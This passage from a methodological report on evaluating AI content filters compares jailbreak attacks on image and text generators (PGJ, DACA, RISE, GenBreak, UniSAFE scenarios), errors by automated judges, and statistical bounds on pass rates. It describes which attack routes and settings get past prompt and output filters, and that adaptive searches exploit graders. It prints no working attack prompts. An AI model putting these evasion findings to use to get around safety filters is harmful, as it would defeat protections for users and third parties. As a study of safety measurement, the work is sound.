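The researchers first had annotators check the test prompts. Many earlier studies had used the I2P collection as harmful requests, but the annotators judged 36.3% of its prompts to be safe or irrelevant and another 35.1% to involve copyright, a category the original labels didn't have. The final set contained 10,000 harmless prompts, 3,750 harmful ones and 2,000 produced by an attack method. For the image filters, the researchers used 6,000 harmless and 5,439 harmful pictures from ten generators.

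| Filter | What it checks | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Prompts | 15.6% | 1.6% |
| DistilBERT classifier | Prompts | 63.5% | 2.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Prompts | 43.8% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini with examples | Prompts | 76.6% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4o | Prompts | 90.8% | 54.8% |
| Multihead Detector | Pictures | 53.5% | 4.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Pictures | 4.0% | 0.3% |
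| Azure's moderation service | Pictures | 21.4% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o | Pictures | 86.4% | 2.9% |

GPT-4o was the best image filter by a wide margin, although it was a poor prompt filter because it flagged more than half of the harmless prompts. The commercial services scored low partly because their policies differ from the benchmark's. For example, the benchmark classifies pictures of politicians and other famous people as unsafe, but a service built to detect nudity and violence would let most of them through.

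Small text classifiers took 17 to 31 milliseconds per prompt, and small image classifiers took 145 to 207 milliseconds per picture. LlavaGuard, a larger model that reads both text and images, took more than 12 seconds per picture. An operator who must return images quickly may therefore choose a weaker output filter, and a test of the stronger filter wouldn't cover that operator's product.

Prompts from an attack method were sometimes easier to catch than ordinary prompts. The DistilBERT classifier caught 98.2% of one set of attack prompts but only 23.2% of ordinary prompts about illegal activities. A tester who used only the attack prompts would have greatly overestimated this filter.

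For the attack test, the researchers put GPT-4o-mini in front of each generator and Multihead Detector behind it, and ran five attacks based on 400 harmful prompts. GPT-4o judged the images. The table gives the range across seven generators.

| Attack | Access | Passed both filters | Passed both filters with a harmful picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | Black-box | 54.0% to 58.5% | 4.8% to 8.3% |
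| PGJ | Black-box | 49.8% to 52.3% | 1.8% to 6.0% |
| SneakyPrompt | Black-box | 6.8% to 8.3% | 6.8% to 8.3% |
| MMA-Diffusion | White-box | 4.3% to 5.3% | 4.3% to 5.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | White-box | 0.5% to 0.8% | 0.5% to 0.8% |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DACA got 228 pictures past both filters, and the judge rated 33 of them harmful. The "bypass rate" here counts every picture that passed both filters, including the other 195, which the filters correctly let through because they were harmless.

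For SneakyPrompt, MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell, the bypass rate equals the success rate on every generator. That would mean every picture from three attacks on seven generators was harmful, which would be surprising, so the two rates may not have been counted independently. The DACA and PGJ rows are better evidence of how far apart the two rates can be.

The two white-box attacks got the fewest prompts past the filters, although they had the most access. MMA-Diffusion still produced more harmful pictures than PGJ on five of the seven generators, because a much larger share of its prompts that passed gave a harmful picture. Both attacks had access to the part of the generator that reads the prompt, but no information about the language-model filter they had to pass. Jin and colleagues suggest that Ring-A-Bell failed because its prompts contain random fragments that a language model easily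 detects. Testing with white-box access to one component gives weak evidence about the others, so a report that describes its testers as having "white-box access" should name the component.

The researchers' definition of a successful jailbreak also requires the picture to match the original request, but the formula for attack success rate in the supplement to *JailbreakDiffBench* omits this condition. Only about 30% of DACA's pictures on Stable Diffusion 1.5 matched the request. This match matters little if the operator wants to keep all gore off the service, but a great deal if the attacker needs a picture of one particular person.

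### Softening a request or blocking it

A generator can also protect users by drawing something milder than the prompt asked for. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in two commercial image models. Google's Nano Banana Pro tends to soften unsafe requests, while Seedream 4.5 relies more on refusing them.

Most of the evidence comes from GenBreak, an attack whose developers had published 100 prompts for each of three categories. The researchers sent each prompt once and used another AI model, Grok 4 Fast, as the judge. The last column is calculated from the others.

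| Category | Model | Refused | Harmless picture | Harmful picture | Harmful share of pictures drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Nano Banana Pro | 2% | 73% | 25% | 26% |
| Nudity | Seedream 4.5 | 58% | 30% | 12% | 29% |
| Violence and gore | Nano Banana Pro | 10% | 65% | 25% | 28% |
| Violence and gore | Seedream 4.5 | 57% | 24% | 19% | 44% |
| Hate | Nano Banana Pro | 43% | 24% | 33% | 58% |
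| Hate | Seedream 4.5 | 11% | 5% | 84% | 94% |

In the nudity category, 98% of the attacks on Nano Banana Pro produced a picture, compared with 42% on Seedream 4.5. But about three-quarters of Nano Banana Pro's pictures were harmless, so the bypass rate alone overstates how vulnerable it is.

Ma and colleagues give Nano Banana Pro an average safe rate of 54.0% in this test and Seedream 4.5 19.7%, counting harmless pictures but not refusals. The pass rate, which counts both as safe, is 72.3% for Nano Banana Pro and 61.7% for Seedream 4.5, a much smaller gap. Seedream 4.5 let fewer harmful pictures through in two of the three categories, but its average is worse because it rarely refused hate content. Its failures were also more severe. The judge gave its pictures a higher average toxicity score in all three categories.

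The researchers' static benchmark of 315 plainly worded harmful prompts shows a similar contrast. Both models refused about 21% of the prompts, but 52% of outcomes were safe for Nano Banana Pro and 40% for Seedream 4.5, this time counting refusals as safe. (The report's summary gives 60% and 48% for the same benchmark and doesn't explain the difference.) Products with similar refusal rates can therefore have quite different pass rates.

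If a product mainly blocks prompts, a safety claim about it depends heavily on the filter, because the generator offers little further protection once a prompt gets through. A search that learns to evade the filter could raise the attack success rate quickly. If the product softens prompts instead, the search also has to find ones that still work after softening.

### Searching production image systems

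Several papers have reported high success rates against DALL·E 3, including 85.7% for the FGPI method and 31.3% for RPG-RT. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) re-tested a range of earlier methods with stricter rules about what counts as a violation, and most of the success disappeared. Its re-runs of PGJ and SneakyPrompt on openly available models came within a few points of the published results, so the methods were working, but neither produced any picture on DALL·E 3 that people confirmed as a violation.

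They also tried the original models from *ART*, which had succeeded more than half the time on three open generators. These models produced no confirmed violations on a local system with strict filters. Another team had released prompts that worked against Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a filter. The researchers tried 2,048 of them, and 0.8% worked on DALL·E 3 according to an automatic judge, while none worked on GPT-Image-2.

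In one experiment, the researchers changed only the score at which the output filter blocks a picture. Two methods that learn from their own successes reached success rates of 8.3% and 13.0% with the loose threshold, and both fell to 0% with the strict one. Training them directly against the strict threshold also gave 0%, because they found too few successes to learn from. This second result may be due as much to the search methods as to the filter.

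The researchers' own search, RISE, looks for general approaches to writing prompts instead of improving one prompt at a time. It needs only to send prompts and see the resulting pictures. Another model scores each picture and gives partial credit for near misses, so the search can make progress before its first full success. Each run of the first phase is limited to 2,500 pictures. A second phase then uses the five best approaches to write new prompts, with up to 1,500 more pictures.

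RISE produced human-confirmed violations for up to 13% of prompts on DALL·E 3, Nano Banana 2 and GPT-Image-2. It made three pictures per prompt and counted the prompt as successful if any of them was a violation. If all prompts were equally likely to succeed and the pictures were independent, 13% per prompt would correspond to about 4.5% per picture. An attacker who kept using a working approach would probably get a violation within a few dozen pictures.

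The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers re-implemented several rival methods themselves, and members of their team labelled the pictures. They counted only explicit violations, so a developer whose policy also forbids borderline pictures would measure higher rates. Even so, they found that older attacks rarely work on current products, which suggests that a list of published jailbreaks is as weak a test for image filters as it is for text filters.

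They also found that the GPT-Image models have two moderation settings, a default and a much more permissive one called "low". A pass rate measured on the default doesn't apply to a customer who selects "low".

### One method, results from 0% to 23%

Four research teams have tested PGJ, so its results show how much a success rate depends on the system and the judge.

| Study | System | Judge | Success rate |
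|---|---|---|---|
| *Mind the Gap* | DistilBert-NSFW and Stable Diffusion 1.5, no output filter | MHSC | 22.0% |
| *Mind the Gap* | GPT-image-2 | MHSC | 2.2% |
| Jin and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 between two filters | GPT-4o | 5.8% |
| Ma and colleagues | Seedream 4.5, hate | Grok 4 Fast | 23.0% |
| Ma and colleagues | Nano Banana Pro, violence and gore | Grok 4 Fast | 2.0% |
| Kharlapenko and colleagues | DALL·E 3 | People | 0% |

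The studies also used different starting prompts and, in some cases, different language models to carry out the method. The ranking of the methods also changes between tests. PGJ produced eleven times as many unsafe pictures as DACA in the first row but fewer than DACA in the third, although both tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5. A vendor who reports that a filter "withstood PGJ" gives a customer very little information unless the vendor also states the system, the harm category and the judge.

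### Uploaded pictures and repeated edits

All the attacks above used written prompts, but many current products also accept photos, combine several photos, or edit a picture over a series of requests. Someone who wants a sexual image of a real person would probably start from a photo, so a search limited to written prompts would miss that attacker's most likely approach.

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested these routes with a fixed set of 6,802 scenarios on 15 models, most of which handle both text and pictures. In the editing scenarios, the photo and the instruction each look harmless alone but are harmful together. Three AI models judged every output, and their average scores agreed closely with human ratings on a sample.

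| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picture from a written prompt | 26.4% | 44.0% |
| Editing one picture | 29.0% | 51.6% |
| Combining several pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| Editing over several requests | 31.3% | 53.9% |

The figures are attack success rates. For GPT-5, every task that involved an existing picture was riskier than a written prompt alone, and combining pictures was the riskiest. For Gemini 2.5, combining pictures was slightly safer than a written prompt, while repeated editing was clearly riskier. A single rate for "image generation" would hide these differences. The scenarios were fixed in advance, so an adaptive search over photos and edits might find considerably more successful attacks.

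### Text and image searches side by side

The table draws on the image studies above and on the earlier tests of text filters.

| | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | A refusal or an answer, and sometimes a filter score | A refusal or a picture, which another model has to interpret |
| Conditions to satisfy | Pass the prompt filter, get a useful answer despite trained refusals, pass the output filter | Pass the prompt filter, get the forbidden thing drawn, pass the output filter |
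| Role of the generator | May refuse, or may give a worse answer to a disguised request | May refuse, soften the request, or lose the forbidden content when the wording changes |
| Randomness | Answers vary, and a tester with the right access can reduce this | Every run gives a new picture, so the output filter faces a new case each time |
| Cost per query | Low for short answers | Higher, because each attempt that passes needs a finished picture and a model to examine it |
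| Unit of harm | Often a series of correct answers | Often one picture |
| Usual budget | 800 queries per scenario in Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search; at least 16,000 per run in McKenzie and colleagues' | 60 queries per prompt for SneakyPrompt; 2,500 pictures per run for RISE |
| Strength of published defences | From small filters that adaptive attacks beat in 71% to 94% of cases to Anthropic's production system, with one high-risk vulnerability in about 1,736 hours | From open systems where up to half of the prompts gave an unsafe picture to products where the best search succeeded on up to 13% of prompts |

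The entries for budget and strength of defences describe individual studies, and the two columns use different measures. The best evidence for text filters is measured in hours of expert work, while the image studies report the share of prompts that succeeded. To convert one into the other, we would need to know how quickly an expert could develop a method like RISE and how often it would then work.

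Ma and colleagues give the text model GPT-5.2 an adversarial safety score of 54.3% and the image model Nano Banana Pro a score of 54.0%. These scores can't be compared because the attacks were different and the image score leaves out refusals.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each rate must validly measure its quantity. They illustrate the first condition with a medical trial. If one group's survival rate covers three years and the other's covers two, a larger sample doesn't make the rates comparable. The same problem arises in comparing a text rate that counts correct answers to chemistry questions with an image rate that counts nude pictures.

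A fair comparison of text and image filters would run one search on both, with the same access, budget and judge. A brief literature search found no such study, though one may exist. The closest match is Lee and colleagues' benchmark, which used the same models and three judges for both kinds of output. GPT-5 produced forbidden text for 6.2% of written requests and forbidden pictures for 26.4%. For Gemini 2.5, the rates were 36.4% and 44.0%. Of the 12 models tested on both tasks, 11 failed more often with pictures. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) describes another benchmark that covers text and image output.

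This is reasonable evidence that the models' safeguards are weaker for pictures on prompts of this kind, but it isn't a matched test of filters. The prompts were fixed, so we don't know whether an adaptive search would widen or close the gap. The text and image scenarios also came from separate lists of targets, with 1,226 for text in nine categories and 781 for images in seven. Lee and colleagues warn that some models may also get low risk scores only because they fail to follow instructions. The small open model Show-o failed on 15.5% of text requests and 60.6% of image requests.

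Patterns can therefore be compared across text and images, but success rates can't. In both media, a search designed for filters can break a system on which older attacks score near zero, and disguising a request to get it past the filter can spoil the output. Several studies with different targets and judges show these patterns. A claim such as "image filters are four times weaker than text filters" would rest only on GPT-5's two rates.

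To measure the difference in levels, a tester could use one model that generates both text and images, and choose a category of prohibited content that can appear in either, such as graphic violence against a named group. The text and image filters would need the same rate of over-refusal. The tester would spend the same amount of money on the search in each medium, because an equal number of queries would give the more expensive medium a larger budget. People would judge both kinds of output against one written rule. The tester would still have to decide how many violent paragraphs do as much harm as one violent picture.

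## Deciding whether an output counts as a failure

A success rate counts the outputs that a judge marks as failures, so a different judge gives a different rate even when the filter and the attacks stay the same. Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describe a red-teaming tool that searched replies for the harmful phrase from the request and reported many jailbreaks. They read the replies and found that most were refusals that quoted the phrase.

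### Judges for text

| Judge | How it decides | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| String match | Looks for words such as "Sure" or "I cannot" | Refusals that open politely, and harmful answers that include a disclaimer |
| Trained classifier | Applies patterns learned from labelled examples | Kinds of harm that the examples didn't include |
| Language model with a rubric | Compares the answer with written instructions | Confident answers that are technically wrong |
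| Expert | Checks whether the content would actually help | Questions outside the expert's own field, and fine details after hours of reading |

A traditional classifier learns the boundary between safe and unsafe content from thousands of labeled examples rather than from the policy itself. The model in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) instead reads a written policy along with the content to be classified. A tester who uses this kind of model to judge outputs can give it the success criteria from the threat model and revise them without collecting new examples. It is slower than a traditional classifier, but speed matters less in a test than in a live filter.

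A language model used as a judge may also refuse to read harmful material, and the answer it is reading may contain an instruction addressed to the judge. Noumi and colleagues advise presenting the answer to the judge strictly as data.

### GuidedBench

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GuidedBench*, reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that most relied on keyword matching. They then ran ten attack methods on five chat models and compared six ways of judging the replies. Their own judge, GuidedEval, gives a language model a checklist for each harmful question, with 4.3 items on average. The items are the specific things and steps a useful answer must contain, and a reply's score is the share of them it includes.

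To compare how often the judges raise false alarms, the researchers collected replies that had failed as attacks in one of five recognisable ways. The table shows the percentage of these replies that each judge wrongly counted as successful attacks. The first judge counts any reply without a refusal word as a success, the second counts any reply with an agreeing word, and the other four use a language model.

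| Failed reply | No refusal word | Agreeing word | PAIR | HarmBench | StrongREJECT | GuidedEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees, then refuses | 7.7 | 84.6 | 16.9 | 30.8 | 21.5 | 5.6 |
| Gives only general advice | 35.8 | 61.6 | 10.1 | 13.3 | 24.6 | 9.1 |
| Only rewords the request | 87.6 | 33.7 | 16.5 | 63.6 | 16.5 | 5.2 |
| Garbled text | 74.2 | 44.7 | 15.2 | 36.3 | 11.4 | 3.6 |
| Misunderstands the question | 72.7 | 65.8 | 11.8 | 22.2 | 38.8 | 7.1 |

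The judges' false-alarm rates ranged from 5% to 88% on replies that only reworded the request. The researchers chose these replies because they tend to fool judges, so the rates don't apply to ordinary outputs. They also used an AI model to sort the replies, and a few contained some harmful information, which makes the rates slightly too high.

Judges also missed harmful answers. One attack method drew harmful answers that came with safety warnings, and earlier language-model judges sometimes rated these answers harmless because of the warnings. Judging errors affected some attacks more than others, enough to change which attacks looked strongest. The judge that looks for refusal words ranked the black-box attacks in almost the reverse order from GuidedEval.

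Some of these attacks had reported success rates above 90% in earlier tests, but the best method averaged about 29% on GuidedBench. The judge accounts for only part of this drop, because Huang and colleagues also removed questions that a model would answer without any jailbreak, which had inflated the earlier rates. GuidedEval also gives partial credit, so a score of 30% could mean that 30% of the questions got complete answers or that every answer contained 30% of the checklist items. The researchers kept only the first 512 tokens of each reply, which may have cut off steps on the checklist.

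The checklist made judges more consistent. When three language models scored the same replies, their scores varied about 82% less with GuidedEval than with the other three rubrics. Some of that improvement comes from the scale. A different yes-or-no verdict changes a judge's score by a full point, while a different answer on one item in a list of four changes it by a quarter of a point. Variance depends on the square of the difference, so a different answer on one checklist item counts for only a sixteenth as much.

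Two human experts also labelled 700 replies and agreed with each other 93% of the time. The language models agreed with them 89% to 97% of the time. These are good results, but an agreement rate doesn't distinguish missed failures from false alarms. If only 5% of replies were harmful, a judge that labelled every reply harmless would agree with a perfect expert 95% of the time while missing every failure.

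### Judges for images

| Judge | How it decides | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity or violence classifier | Looks for visual features learned from labelled pictures | Hateful symbols, identity and consent, and anything else outside its categories |
| Vision-language model | Reads the picture against a written policy | Small details, unfamiliar local symbols, and pictures it refuses to examine |
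| Human panel | Several people apply a rule and vote | Cases that depend on facts outside the picture, and symbols that none of them knows |

Every picture returned has to be examined, so the keyword problem has no direct equivalent here. But image classifiers disagree about where a category begins. In the *Mind the Gap* test of SDXL, using the same prompts, filter and generator, switching the detector from MHSC to Q16 raised the share of prompts whose first picture was flagged as unsafe from 18.7% to 30.0%. These figures alone don't show which detector was more accurate.

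Some image failures take an expert to recognize. OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT Images 2.0 would draw pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous biological substances, and asked a bioweapons expert to check them. OpenAI reports that in limited cases the expert found the pictures accurate enough to be potentially helpful. A nudity or violence classifier would not have flagged them. The company then treated the model as if it had high biological capability and built an image-specific policy for its filter.

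The definition of failure can also change between releases. OpenAI says it has moved from matching outputs against a list of forbidden categories to judging the real risk of harm from each output. The change is sensible, but scores from before and after it can't be compared directly.

### How judge errors distort the rate

Noumi and colleagues work through an example of a typical pattern-matching judge. It catches 90% of true failures and wrongly flags 30% of safe outputs, and 5% of attempts are true failures. These are the researchers' rough figures, not measurements. In 1,000 attempts:

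| | Flagged by the judge | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Safe outputs | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 330 | 670 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 330 of 1,000 outputs as failures, but only 45 of those, about 14%, are real failures. It therefore reports an attack success rate of 33% when the true rate is 5%. Safe outputs are so much more common than failures that even a moderate false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

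A second judge can check the first judge's alarms. Suppose it catches 85% of true failures and wrongly flags 10% of safe outputs, and its errors are independent of the first judge's. About 67 alarms remain, and 38 of them (57%) are real. This saves reviewers a lot of work, but the pair misses 12 of the 50 true failures, while the first judge alone missed 5. A developer looking for weaknesses to fix may accept the extra misses, but in an assurance claim, each missed failure makes the filter look better than it is.

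If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the true rate can be recovered. Let s be the share of true failures that the judge catches, f the share of safe outputs that it wrongly flags, and α the true attack success rate. The rate the judge reports, r, is on average

r = s × α + f × (1 − α),

as Chouldechova and colleagues set out. Solving for α gives

α = (r − f) / (s − f).

In the example, (0.33 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.05, which is the true rate.

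### When the correction fails

The correction depends heavily on f when failures are rare. If the false-alarm rate in the example were 31% instead of 30%, the corrected rate would fall from 5% to 3.4%, and at 29% it would rise to 6.6%. If the judge reported a rate of 28%, the formula would give a negative answer, so either the error rates are wrong or the count is off by chance. If s and f are nearly equal, the judge can barely distinguish failures from safe outputs, and dividing by the tiny difference makes the result meaningless.

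Filters that work well are especially hard to measure with an imperfect judge. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and reports a 1% attack success rate. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of safe outputs, the corrected rate is about 0.6%. If it wrongly flags 1%, the corrected rate is zero. The tester would have to know the false-alarm rate to within a fraction of a percentage point.

It is often easier to have people check every output the judge flags. If it flags 30 of 3,000 attempts, reviewers might confirm 20 as failures. They would also need to check a random sample of the unflagged outputs to estimate how many failures the judge missed. One failure in a sample of 300 would suggest about ten among all 2,970 unflagged outputs, but an estimate based on a single case is very uncertain.

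A judge's error rates measured on one system may not apply to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail on half of all attempts. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it reports a failure rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other, which suggests a difference in safety that doesn't exist. Those figures fit a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of safe outputs on the first system, but catches 76% of failures and wrongly flags 16% of safe outputs on the second.

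One study found that the chat model Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely, which both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often misclassified as harmful. Attacks can also cause errors in judging. Some add random-looking text to a prompt, which may make the model produce nonsense that some common judges count as success. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method.

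Repeated tries cause another problem, because the formula assumes one output per request. Suppose a tester makes 100 tries at each request and counts the request as broken if the judge flags any of them. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs, independently each time, about 63% of requests would count as broken even if every output were safe.

An adaptive search makes false alarms even more likely because it keeps whatever scores well, including outputs the judge wrongly counts as failures. When Anthropic paid people to attack its early classifiers, the best reports mostly exploited the grading. A judge that did not guide the search should therefore also score the result.

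### Outputs that the judge could not score

Sometimes the judge returns no verdict, for example because the connection failed or the judge refused to read the output. Noumi and colleagues found that many red-teaming tools record such attempts as failed attacks, and confirmed this in their own evaluation of PyRIT, a widely used open tool. They expect missing verdicts to be more common among successful attacks, since the most harmful answers are the most likely to trigger a refusal. If so, the count of successful attacks leaves out the worst outputs, which makes the system look safer than it is.

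Huang and colleagues chose their judge models partly to avoid gaps in the data, because models with strict safety filters often refused to score harmful answers.

If the judge refuses to rate an output, that doesn't show whether the user saw something harmful, whereas if the filter under test blocks the output, the user saw nothing and the attack failed. If a test of 1,000 attempts finds 5 filter failures and the judge gives no verdict on 40 other outputs, the attack success rate according to that judge is between 0.5% and 4.5%, and reporting that range is more honest than reporting 0.5%.

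### When the judge resembles the filter

A judge in a filter test mostly evaluates outputs that the filter has already let through, so any failures among them are ones the filter missed. If the judge is a model similar to the filter, with similar training, it will probably miss many of them too.

Suppose a generator produces 1,000 forbidden pictures and the filter misses 100 of them. A judge that catches 90% of forbidden pictures, with errors unrelated to the filter's, would find 90 of the 100. A judge that also catches 90% of all forbidden pictures but shares most of the filter's blind spots might find only 20. The reported number of failures would then fall from 90 to 20, even though users see the same 100 forbidden pictures.

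The correction formula doesn't solve this if the tester uses the judge's overall rate of 90%, because the rate is 20% on the pictures that matter here. To measure the 20% rate, people have to label a sample of outputs that passed the filter, including ones the judge called safe.

Noumi and colleagues argue that two judges from the same family of models that differ only in their instructions tend to make the same mistakes, so the second may add nothing. As the second judge, they recommend a judge from another provider, a judge that examines a different kind of evidence, or a fixed rule about something the model can't fake. For an image filter, it could be a human panel that hasn't seen the filter's verdicts.

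### Ten judgements per image in ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI used an AI grader to judge the pictures in its test of ChatGPT Images 2.0. It ran the grader with high reasoning effort and used the consensus of ten judgements on each picture. The system card doesn't specify whether consensus means a majority or something stricter.

Taking the majority of repeated readings makes a grader more consistent. This reduces random errors when the grader is usually right, but makes mistakes more likely when it is usually wrong. Suppose a grader recognises a certain violation 80% of the time, independently on each reading. At least six of ten readings will be right about 97% of the time. If the grader recognises another violation only 30% of the time, perhaps because it depends on a symbol the model rarely saw in training, at least six readings will be right less than 5% of the time, so the majority will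 almost never flag it.

OpenAI doesn't publish the grader's error rate, and its measure of safe output counts as safe every picture the grader passed. The grader found 685 violations among 3,112 pictures. In standard mode, the filters would have missed 27 of those violations, for an attack success rate of about 0.9% of all pictures. If the grader had no false alarms but caught only 90% of the true violations, there would be about 76 more among the pictures it passed. If the filters caught those as often as the others, about three more would reach users, and the attack success rate would barely change. If the filters missed all 76, the rate would be about 3.3%.

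The filter that checks images is itself a model trained to reason about OpenAI's policies. The card doesn't explain how the grader differs from that filter, so a reader can't tell which of those two cases is closer to the truth. Having people label a few hundred images that both the grader and the filter passed would help settle this.

### Images that are illegal to make

Possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in most countries, so developers can't test for it in the usual way. Runway, which makes video and image generators, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it tests models before release "to the extent legally permissible", a limit that varies by country.

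In the UK, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph of a child, including a computer-made image that looks like a photograph. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce such images. Under that proposal, calling its work red-teaming would not protect a company that lacked authorisation.

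US federal law bans possessing computer-made images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child in sexually explicit conduct. At the end of 2025, it had no general exemption for safety testing. It offers a defence to someone who had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, but that would be little help to a program that generates thousands of images. US and UK rules may have changed since then, so testers need current legal advice, and UK testers also need to check whether the authorisation scheme is in force and who qualifies.

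Developers can still measure parts of the system. Testing the prompt filter on written requests with the generator switched off gives a bypass rate but doesn't show what the generator would have drawn. Developers can also test substitutes, such as whether one classifier recognises nudity in adults and another estimates age correctly. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* warns that detectors built from such substitutes miss abuse material that doesn't fit their signals. It adds that buyers usually can't find out how often a detector misses AI-generated material.

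A more direct option is to test a detector on real material that an authorised body already holds. OpenAI did this with a classifier it released to vetted organisations in November 2026, along with a model card (OpenAI, 2026). The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which runs the main US reporting system, helped OpenAI train and test the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases.

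Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcome the card as a rare disclosure in this field and highlight a racial gap in its results. The main detection signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. A single detection rate for all children would have hidden this gap. They also point out that other developers publish no such cards, so nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better.

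The other published figures measure different things. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. That would mean much less work for reviewers, but the estimate is relative to the old tool, and both may miss the same images. One early partner, fal, reported that reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, but this doesn't show how much the classifier missed. Another partner, SafetyKit, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, but this covers only one kind of image.

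None of these figures is an attack success rate for an image generator. A classifier tested on past cases and user uploads may perform differently on the pictures a particular generator would make, especially after a search has looked for ones it misses. Tests of the prompt filter and of substitutes don't cover those pictures either. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 mentions several sets of evaluations for higher-risk categories involving minors but gives no separate results for them. How often a persistent attacker could get abuse material out of the complete product remains unmeasured, and anyone reporting an overall pass rate should state whether it excludes this category or uses a substitute for it.

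## Turning counts into a pass rate with an error bound

After a judge scores the outputs, the tester can calculate the attack success rate and the pass rate for that test. A claim about untested attempts also needs an error bound, which is the highest true attack success rate at which the observed result would not be surprising. The bounds below assume the judge makes no mistakes, so any judging errors add to the uncertainty.

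### When a test finds no failures

Suppose each attempt has the same chance p of getting forbidden output to the user, and the attempts are independent. The chance that the system withstands all n attempts is

(1 − p)^n.

If p is large, a clean result is unlikely. By convention, testers rule out every value of p that would have given a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so

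p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Attempts without a failure | Highest rate still possible | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 0.14% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this bound to published safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, has 520 entries. A system that withstands all of them has a measured pass rate of 100%, but its true attack success rate could still be as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174, at 95% confidence.

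The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.57%, a test like this would find at least one failure at least 95% of the time. This differs from a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.57%, which also depends on what was known about the filter beforehand.

The same formula gives the chance that a flawed system passes every prompt. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59.4% of the time and a list of 2,100 prompts 12.2% of the time. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,000 prompts to bring that chance below 5%. At a true failure rate of 1%, 299 prompts are enough.

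When a test finds failures, the equivalent bound is the highest p that would still give a 5% chance of seeing that many failures or fewer. For large n it is roughly 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 7.8/n after three. A single failure in 520 attempts raises the bound from 0.57% to 0.91%.

### Near-duplicate prompts

Test prompts are rarely independent. Prompt writers often fill in a few templates with different details, or ask a language model for paraphrases. If a filter blocks one version, it will probably block the others, so each extra version adds less information than a prompt based on a new idea would.

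Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ measures how similarly the members of a family behave, from 0 (no more alike than any other prompts) to 1 (always the same result). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Here is what happens to a clean result on 520 prompts.

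| Families | ρ | Effective sample | Highest rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, all independent | 0 | 520 | 0.57% |
| 10 prompts each | 0.1 | 274 | 1.1% |
| 25 prompts each | 0.1 | 153 | 1.9% |
| 10 prompts each | 1 | 52 | 5.6% |

These adjusted bounds are approximate. For a published figure, Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which assumes that each family has its own failure rate and estimates how widely those rates vary.

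A tester has to estimate ρ from results, because prompts that look alike don't necessarily succeed or fail together. But similar wording is a reason to check whether they do. Kaur compared the wording of two common benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with that of 9,089 real user queries. On average, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries.

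Running the same prompt several times creates families too. In the model card for its chat model Claude 2, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response from the card. Kaur points out that this rate is more relevant because users receive responses.

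### Recovering the counts behind ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 gives results for two versions of the model, Sunburst and Flare, with the older Images 2.0 as a baseline. The tables give percentages but not the number of prompts, so a reader can't calculate an error bound. OpenAI warns in the card that sample sizes differ between policy areas and affect precision.

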